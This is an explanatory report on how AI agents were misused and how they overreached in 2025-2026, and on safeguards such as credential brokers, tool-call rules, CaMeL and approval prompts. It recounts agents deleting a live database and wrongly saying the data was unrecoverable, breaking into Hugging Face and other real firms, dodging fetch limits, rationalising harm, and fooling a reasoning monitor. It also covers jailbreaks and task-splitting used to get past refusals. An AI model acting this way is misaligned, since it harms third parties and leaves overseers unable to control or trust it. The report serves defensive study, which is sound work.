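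The activist's case shows how much work one person can now do with agents. In the spring of 2026, a French speaker attacked 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. From one campaign platform, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then combined the stolen data with earlier leaks in a dark-web search engine that let visitors search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. The operation lasted a month and ran on stolen API keys.

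Operators have also found ways to deal with results that their agents make up. One criminal's system retested its agents' findings to check that the access worked before adding them to its report. A Chinese-speaking group, which included at least two undergraduates, told its agents to supply evidence for their findings.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the data into money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, which fits the view in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers add AI to "old playbooks to move faster". Any thief could have used the stolen credentials, but with AI one thief can now use hundreds of them.

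Google's reports changed in the same way during the year. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May, Google was describing the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which Google published in October, advises companies on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ready-made agent frameworks. In November, Google announced that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Google has a commercial interest in these warnings, and its summary of the November findings, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), also promotes a Google defence product.

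### Accounts for people who do not exist

Fraudsters and propagandists often need accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people. Opening these accounts takes some effort, and keeping up believable conversations on each one used to take far more.

A Chinese app studio used Claude to write messages for fake profiles on its dating apps. The studio ran more than 20 apps that promised real human matches, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 90 for each person. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls and social media follows, which Claude could not do, to convince suspicious users that the profiles were real.

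OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes a smaller scheme, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators used both an automated chatbot and messages they generated by manually prompting ChatGPT.

Political influence operations gained much less from their fake accounts. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and promoted them through more than 300 accounts on X, but hardly anybody responded. OpenAI reported a similar result in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One group, probably working for Chinese provincial governments, posed as Americans angry about electricity prices. It asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage its accounts on several platforms, but most of the posts OpenAI identified drew little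 or no engagement.

An agent can post from 300 accounts, but it can't make people read the posts. In Anthropic's cases, operations reached their widest real audiences through state radio and television. A Russian operation in Latin America used the older method of hiring people. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, it set up a fake research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. The staff produced much of what the centre published themselves.

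### Do agents refuse?

AgentHarm, a benchmark that Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in October 2024, was an early test of whether models would carry out harmful tasks as agents. It gave them 110 openly malicious tasks that took several steps with simulated tools, such as finding and contacting someone who makes fake passports. GPT-4o refused about half of the tasks, and Mistral Large 2 refused about 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%, but that fell to 17% when the researchers added a standard text designed to get around safety training. Models tricked this way could usually still complete the tasks.

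Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have had related problems. Cartagena and Teixeira's 2026 tests, for example, found frontier models refusing a request in words while carrying it out with their tools. In tests that Anthropic described in a February 2026 risk report, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, were more open to misuse in some settings where they used a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This included "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development". SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* specifies that the model was operating a graphical interface in those settings.

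The agents in the *SEAM* tests may simply have overlooked the hazard, but oversight can't explain why a model would "knowingly" help. The published quotations include no rate for this behavior, and "in small ways" is vague. Anthropic has since released newer Opus models.

In real cases, criminals rarely state their purpose, a difficulty that benchmarks like AgentHarm leave out. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware made about ten plainly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten. It did worse when the developer split the work into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. Claude also refused when two units linked to Iran's security services asked it outright to profile people, but it built many of the tools they needed to do so themselves. The espionage group of 2025 had built software that automatically divided its attacks into harmless-looking tasks.

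The dating apps gave Claude almost nothing to refuse, because the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app and no single conversation revealed that the users had paid to meet real people. Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who disclosed a serious illness, but still continued the role-play.

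When one model refuses a request, the user can also take it to another. One platform for life-science researchers accessed Claude despite Anthropic's regional ban, and its developer set it up to send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

### What the companies cannot see

Almost everything known about this kind of misuse comes from companies reviewing their own records. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they can't show how common misuse is. They are also weak evidence of a trend, because a company that gets better at detecting misuse will report more cases even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

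The attackers who go undetected are probably the careful ones. Anthropic makes this point about biology, where it regards open malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. Stolen API keys make detection even harder because the activity seems to come from a legitimate customer.

Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another model for suggested replies and a third for pictures. Anthropic learned of some misuse only because Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had secretly been passing its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person.

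Investigators who start with the victim can fill some of these gaps. Mandiant responds to break-ins regardless of which model the attacker used, and Google's November report covers tools other than its own. But investigators may still have to guess whether a person or an agent used a stolen credential.

It is hard to know what people who misuse agents would have done without them. Anthropic tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth AI added to each operation, but has no comparison group. ShinyHunters, for example, was already known for large thefts.

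Models with downloadable weights leave the largest gap in monitoring, because someone who runs one on their own computer creates no record at any AI company. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running such Chinese models locally. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not disable the finished platform, which uses a model on local machines.

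## What have agents done with access nobody meant them to use?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of cases in which their own agents broke into somebody's system during a test. The agents overreached, with no attacker involved. A company has much fuller records of such a case than of a criminal's use of its model, where it usually sees only part of the operation.

These accidents are relevant to misuse because a service checks an agent's credentials, not the reason for its actions. If an agent can delete a company's database by mistake, a dishonest employee or an outsider who hijacks the agent can make it do so on purpose. An accident probably does less damage than the access allows, since an agent only trying to finish its task has no reason to look for the most damaging thing it could do.

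This inference has limits. In the worst cases, the companies were testing models with the usual safeguards switched off, so a criminal who gave a public product the same task might get a refusal. Some accidents also depended on a misunderstanding that a deliberate attacker would not share.

### A deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the app's live database. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had "panicked" after a query came back empty.

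The agent could do this because Replit did not yet separate the development database from the one that served the finished app. The agent needed to change data to build the app, and the same access let it delete the real records. Lemkin had repeated his instruction several times, partly in capitals, but nothing outside the conversation enforced the freeze, so the database executed the command.

Lemkin found out quickly because he was working with the agent at the time. The agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered the records with Replit's rollback feature, so the lasting damage was small. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate the two databases.

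A careless temporary worker with the same access could also have wiped the database, so the weakness was largely an old one. Someone who wanted to destroy the records would have had a reason to look for the backups too.

### Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the model was working on a health research task at the time. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. Coker describes the entry as a hack, so the model was apparently not using a login that the government had issued for this purpose.

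The known harm is limited. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems.

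OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. Albanese made the incident public about two weeks later and complained to OpenAI about the late disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too. If a thief had sent the agent to collect those files, they would have had twelve weeks to use or sell them before the agency heard anything.

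### Real forms on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four categories of smaller cases, found in the company's tests and its staff's use of Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it.

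Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It does not name the organisations, partly at their own request, so outsiders have little way to check these claims.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a killing. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip went to a Philadelphia police site in July and was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

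This involved no credentials, because an anonymous tip form accepts whatever a visitor types. Someone who wanted to mislead the police could have typed the tip by hand, but with an agent they could send hundreds of tips, each worded differently and matched to a real case.

The link-shortening cases are more relevant to whether an agent can widen its own access. Somebody had deliberately limited the page-fetching tool, and Claude got past the limit without a new credential or anyone's help. An owner who sets such a limit may not realise that the agent can get around it.

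### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release could find and exploit software flaws. Both ran without the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident and explained that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

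The agents depended on credentials from several sources. OpenAI itself supplied the first. The test machines downloaded software from an internal package store, and many research workloads shared one credential for the store, according to OpenAI's later technical report on the incident. In May, agents in separate runs began leaving each other notes in the store, which the shared credential already allowed them to do. One note read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

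On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in the store to obtain an administrator's credential. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the store unavailable, OpenAI took the store offline. By the next day, OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads.

Removing that credential closed one route but did not prevent the intrusion. On 8 July, a day after the cyber tests resumed, agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get around the controls that kept them off the internet.

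On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts could make changes on the platform, then posted the credentials where agents in other runs could use them. The agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts at four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two.

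Using those credentials required little skill, since anyone who came across them could have done it, but the agent had to treat a stranger's credential as something it was free to use. OpenAI's models had done this before. In May, an agent in an unrelated training task used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file.

The agents combined the user credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain production credentials, which belong to the systems that serve real customers. They used these to get further credentials for the company's private network, cloud services, code repositories and internal messaging. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one of these workers to having administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

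They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. On 13 July, they changed a private repository and submitted a draft change to the company's code, but the draft never reached a released product. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

Some stolen credentials were of little use. One agent running on GPT-5.6 took a temporary credential from a production worker and tried to explore the wider system with it. The credential let the agent read about that worker and the programs on it, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for anything else.

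Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems, and that day the agents read 956 secrets from its credential store. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first obtained production credentials, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in their files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

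Some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would partly explain the agents' behavior. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which helps with hard problems but is dangerous when the only way to succeed is to cheat.

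By 12 July, the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's production database and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They took these while trying to get answers to a test and had little use for most of them, but an extortionist would have found them extremely valuable. OpenAI tells other organisations to treat deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat, and expects such attacks to be more sophisticated than this one.

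OpenAI also reports that the models were far less likely to compromise outside systems when it ran the test with the instructions and software from its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is encouraging for customers whose agents might overreach, but less reassuring about criminals, who have no interest in restraining an agent and may control all of its instructions.

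### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of runs that the first search had missed.

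All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration in the environment, which an outside testing company had built, had left the machines online, so Claude did not have to escape from anything to reach the internet.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
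|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then argued that it was in a simulation |
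| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case in less depth |

To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account with the package registry, which required an email address. The first email provider it tried wanted a phone number, which would cost money. Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free email provider that was open to anyone and that the registry had not blocked, so the lack of a payment credential only delayed it.

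Mythos 5 stole credentials from a security company it had not previously encountered. The company's scanner routinely installed new packages to check them for malware, and the model's package sent the scanner's credentials back to the model. A criminal who published the same package could have stolen the credentials without choosing a victim in advance.

Anthropic identified the first three cases on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, although the earliest of the three dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything. The fourth case dated from January, so it went undetected for about seven months. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was enough time to intervene if anyone had been watching. Victims who miss a break-in by an agent that makes no effort to hide may also miss one by a careful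 thief, who would not notify them afterwards.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. Claude had said the systems were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that this was why Claude attacked them. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real.

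On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have used what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but generally continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same results without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system, so an inability to recognise one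 does not fully explain the model's behaviour.

Of the other two models, the internal research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its original instructions didn't clearly state what was out of bounds, and doing so might have prevented some of the damage.

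Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested Mythos 5 and newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Their 30% rate may therefore be weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

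Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because ordinary users do not tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is little reassurance about misuse, because criminals do. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 had to claim that the attacks were authorised testing. Mythos 5 received a false statement about its internet connection, but it came up with much of the reasoning that explained away the contrary evidence. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real. Other safeguards that Anthropic tested, including the filters on its public Fable 5 model, would have blocked the attack.

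### Bad sandboxes, or too little sandbox?

Anthropic's four incidents are weak evidence against sandboxes, because the testing company had not isolated the machines as intended. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. It had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as a single layer of defence, as it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), and nobody had properly checked that configuration.

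The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, which was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If anything, these results are an argument for isolating tests from the internet. They also show that a tester can know about the connection and still fail to keep the model within the exercise.

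The Hugging Face case is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated", but the agents got out through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about and that checking the settings would not have revealed.

Even so, the environment was not sealed, because it was connected to a shared package store that could reach other systems. Check Point's September attack on ChatGPT also went through a shared package store. OpenAI now says that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can get around the block through shared services. By that standard the sandbox was incomplete. An air-gapped system with its software already installed would not have had this opening.

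But the package store was there because agents need software to do realistic work, and supplying all of it in advance is slow and inflexible. Lampson rejected total isolation as impractical in 1973 for much the same reason. If every useful sandbox has some connection to other systems, its safety depends on how well those connections withstand the model inside. The incident therefore supports both sides. Better isolation would probably have prevented it, but OpenAI's engineers had thought their isolation was good enough.

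Anthropic's August review offers some evidence that sandboxes can work. Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software to reach outside systems. The models had exploited various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The review covers one company's tools over a limited period, and Anthropic's first search of its cyber tests had missed an incident.

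The UK institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic went further in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. These restrictions make the tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently on a copy of the web.

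A tester can accept that drawback because a test does not need a real victim. Lemkin's agent could also have done most of its work on a copy of the database, but an agent that pays bills has to use the real bank account.

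## Which safeguards limit the damage, and how well do they work?

An owner who lets an agent work in real accounts has to limit what it can do there. The owner can restrict the credential, the program that holds it, or how the agent chooses its actions, or can block an action just before it goes ahead. Developers can also train the model to behave better, and owners can learn to shut the agent off faster.

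A safeguard that works against one kind of misuse may do nothing about another. In the table, a malicious user is someone who deliberately directs an agent to harm others.

| What the safeguard limits | Hijacked agent | Stolen token | Malicious user | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a credential permits | Caps the damage | Caps the damage | Caps it if an employer sets the limits, but not on the user's own accounts | Caps the damage |
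| Who can use the credential, and for what | Blocks requests outside the task | Makes the token useless elsewhere, if the program guarding it is secure | Same as above | Blocks requests outside the task |
| How the agent chooses its actions | Strong protection | None, because the thief uses other software | Little, because these designs trust the user | Some |
| What goes ahead without a person | Helps if the person reads the request | None, unless the service itself asks | None if the user is the one approving | Helps if the person reads the request |
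| What the model is willing to do | Makes success less likely | None | Makes success less likely | Makes it less likely |
| How long the access lasts | Prevents later damage | Prevents later damage | Helps once a company or service notices | Prevents later damage |

### Giving the agent less access

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It works regardless of why a request is harmful, because a service will refuse to delete files through a read-only token whether the request comes from a thief, a hijacked agent or a confused agent.

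It is hard to know in advance which permissions a task needs. A payroll program makes the same requests every month, but an agent decides how to do a job while doing it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from company records. It could process the records on the company's own machine or send them to an outside service. Either method would produce the report, but sending the records out discloses them to another company, so permission to process them internally shouldn't cover it. A research system called MiniScope therefore selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan. The plan may still change once the agent has opened the first file, so owners are tempted to grant more permissions than necessary at the start.

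Short-lived access tokens give a thief less time to act, but sometimes still enough. An access token often lasts an hour, and the thief who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed only a few minutes. A thief who also has the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens.

Expiry also helps when no credential has been stolen. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes "lingering authority", in which a permission for one part of a job stays valid after that part is finished. A system called PORTICO cancels the permission as soon as the subtask ends. If an assistant needs the customer list for ten minutes to address a mailing, hostile instructions that arrive an hour later then can't make it send the list to a stranger.

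A company can also give an agent its own account instead of an employee's. The agent can have fewer permissions than the employee, its actions appear under its own name in the logs, and the company can disable the account without locking anybody out. OpenAI similarly recommends a separate API key for each project or team, so that usage is easier to trace. Personal agents mostly don't have this safeguard, because one that signs in to a shop uses its owner's account.

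None of these measures can distinguish a good use of a permission from a bad one. An agent with permission to edit the supplier list could also "tidy" it without being asked. One study in Rashidi's review found that coding agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and none of the access-control papers in the review addressed this.

### Brokers that hold the secret

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the credential and carries out only permitted requests. For example, when the agent requests a $412 payment to a supplier, the broker checks the request against its rules, attaches the credential, makes the payment and returns the result. Most agent software already keeps access tokens away from the model, so the broker's important addition is an independent check that the request falls within what someone delegated.

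Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker in about 160 lines of code, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes. The broker issues each agent a signed token that names the agent and lists what it may do. If a main agent passes part of its job to a sub-agent, the broker issues a new token, which can have fewer permissions than the old one but never more. For every tool call, the broker checks the signature, the caller's identity, the listed permissions and whether anybody has revoked the token, and it decides without using a language model.

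The broker blocked all four attacks that had succeeded against an ordinary setup, including a hijacking and the reuse of a stolen token. It also withstood 11 further attacks aimed at its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In the simulated company with 8,100 combinations of tools and files, a hijacked sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 combinations instead of all of them. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to write its request.

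A real company should expect a figure higher than 1.5, because the simulation gave the broker the exact requirements of each subtask, whereas a company has to work them out and write them down. The tests also didn't measure how often overly narrow rules caused legitimate jobs to fail. In one test, a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to.

A hijacked agent can still misuse requests that the broker allows, for example by paying a real invoice twice. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP that further limits such misuse. The user approves a precise description of one operation, and the program holding the credential carries out only that operation.

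Consumers can now use something similar for shopping. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the wallet uses payment tokens and Face ID. The wallet launched on 13 November for dots belonging to Pro subscribers in the United States.

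The wallet is more restrictive than a password manager because it checks with the owner for each purchase, whereas a dot that has signed in can keep using its session. The card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, so the owner may get her money back after a mistake. The wallet is less convenient, partly because of the extra check and partly because shops' fraud filters may still block the agent, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*.

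A broker is also an attractive target, as Salesloft's store of tokens was. A broker that serves one company puts less at risk than one that serves thousands, but anyone who controls it can use every credential it holds.

### Rules that check each tool call

Progent, a research system from 2025, uses ordinary software to check each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules before the call runs. Each rule names a tool and limits what the agent may put in the request. For example, a rule might let an agent send email only to addresses at the owner's company, or read files only in one folder. If the software blocks a call, it notifies the agent so that the agent can try something else. According to Zhou and Zhang, loosening the rules requires approval.

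Users don't have to write these rules themselves, because Progent can have a language model draft them from the user's request. The drafted rules may be wrong, but the software applies them consistently, no matter how persuasive an email is.

Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to hostile text meant to divert them. In the first version of their paper, they reported that Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% and left agents about as useful for ordinary work. Another system in Rashidi's review, the Open Agent Passport, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. That result assumes nobody has compromised the software doing the checking.

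Rules that list what an agent may do are much safer than rules that list what it may not. Many developers write the second kind, for instance by forbidding the command that deletes files. But a computer usually offers several ways to delete a file, and a model can use most of them. A project called ShellSieve collected 1,709 lists of forbidden actions from GitHub and used a language model to look for workarounds. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. These lists were for coding agents, and it is much easier to forbid one of five tools in a mail program.

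Every approach of this kind assumes that the rules are right. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement systems in the review dealt with mistakes made by the policy's writer. Some attacks also need only the action that the task requires. An assistant asked to pay an invoice must be able to make a payment, and a rule about who may receive money won't help if the attacker is an approved recipient.

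### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a safeguard that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote.

Suppose the owner asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Acme.

1. One model sees the owner's request but none of her emails. It writes a short program that finds Acme's latest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
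2. A second model reads the email and extracts the two numbers. It has no tools, so if the email tells it to forward the whole mailbox, it has no way to do so.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the software checks a policy. The policy might accept an amount from an email but require the account number to come from the owner's own records. If the number came from the email, the software blocks the payment or asks her.

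The fourth step is essential because, without it, an attacker who couldn't add actions to the plan could still change where the money goes. As Zhou and Zhang point out, this type of design depends on accurate labels and good policies, so somebody still has to decide that account numbers from emails are untrustworthy.

CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

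CaMeL performs worst when the right next step depends on what a message says. The first model can plan for "Pay Acme's invoice", but not for "deal with whatever Anna asks for in her email", because it isn't allowed to see Anna's email. Many people want an agent precisely for open-ended requests like this. CaMeL also can't stop a hostile email from making the second model write a false summary, which would misinform its reader even though the software handled it correctly.

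Neither CaMeL nor Progent protects a stolen token, because a thief can use it without running either system. They also do little to stop a malicious user, because they treat the user's instructions as legitimate. But they have a clear advantage over a better-trained model against hijacking, because an attacker can't get a forbidden action past an ordinary program by repeatedly rewording an email.

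### Do people read approval requests?

A dot asks its owner before it buys or books anything, and it leaves password changes and money transfers to the owner. Owners also choose how freely it can open websites. Xcelcor describes an "Always ask" setting, under which the dot needs approval for each new site, and notes that OpenAI advises against "Always allow".

A hijacked agent can get past a confirmation button if the owner taps it in a moment of inattention, but it needs her active help if she has to type a new password herself.

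Users will probably pay little attention to an agent's approval requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied people installing phone apps that listed the access they requested. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. The study long predates AI agents, and a request to spend $300 is easier to understand than a list of phone permissions, but agents also ask for approval much more often.

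In an example from its own use of Codex, OpenAI reports that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but an automatic reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven.

A person in the same position would have seen about a hundred harmless requests for every one to reject. It's hard to read that many carefully, and people who get tired of it may click "yes" without reading or, worse, weaken the safeguards themselves. OpenAI concluded that "Approval friction harms security". According to Claw Times, it found that some users approved actions they didn't understand, while others wrote overly permissive rules or switched off the sandbox.

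The reviewer is a separate AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex sends it the request, and the reviewer replies with a decision and a reason. After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. In the example, Codex found a safer way in four of the seven cases and stopped in the other three. OpenAI says that, over many sessions, work stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often.

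That is much more convenient, but the figures don't show how many dangerous actions the reviewer missed, because the reviewer itself classified which ones were dangerous. It is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. However, repetition doesn't make it less careful, and it can refer the rare difficult case to a person who hasn't already reviewed 700 others.

An approval also has to come at the right time. Claude Code asked developers whether they trusted a project before working on it, but a flaw let a malicious project steal data, including API keys, before they answered. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Approvals can also come too early. According to OpenAI, Codex users can approve a type of action for the rest of a session. This spares them later questions, but it also covers requests they haven't seen.

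Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an example from finance. A trading agent gets approval for an order and queues it. The market then becomes much riskier and the firm lowers the agent's limit, but the program that processes the queue still sends the order because it was already approved. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the limits and checking the number again just before the trade, so that an order approved under version 41 fails once version 42 is in force. In Shajari's tests with a simulated broker, the software rejected such outdated orders.

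### Better-behaved models and Lockdown Mode

Training is the only safeguard here that applies wherever the model is used. It can make a model more likely to ignore instructions in a web page, refuse a criminal's request or stop before it deletes something important. Because training doesn't guarantee this behavior, persistent attackers still get through, as the hijacking competition showed.

Filters are separate programs that look for hostile text on the way in or for secrets on the way out. Attackers can get past many of them by adapting to how they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including several filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero.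 A filter tested only against older attacks can therefore look much better than it is. Dantuluri and Sundi say that security which depends on the model not being hijacked "is not security". That is a sensible rule for deciding whether an agent should have a bank credential, but it is too harsh as a general claim, because lowering the success rate of attacks does spare some victims.

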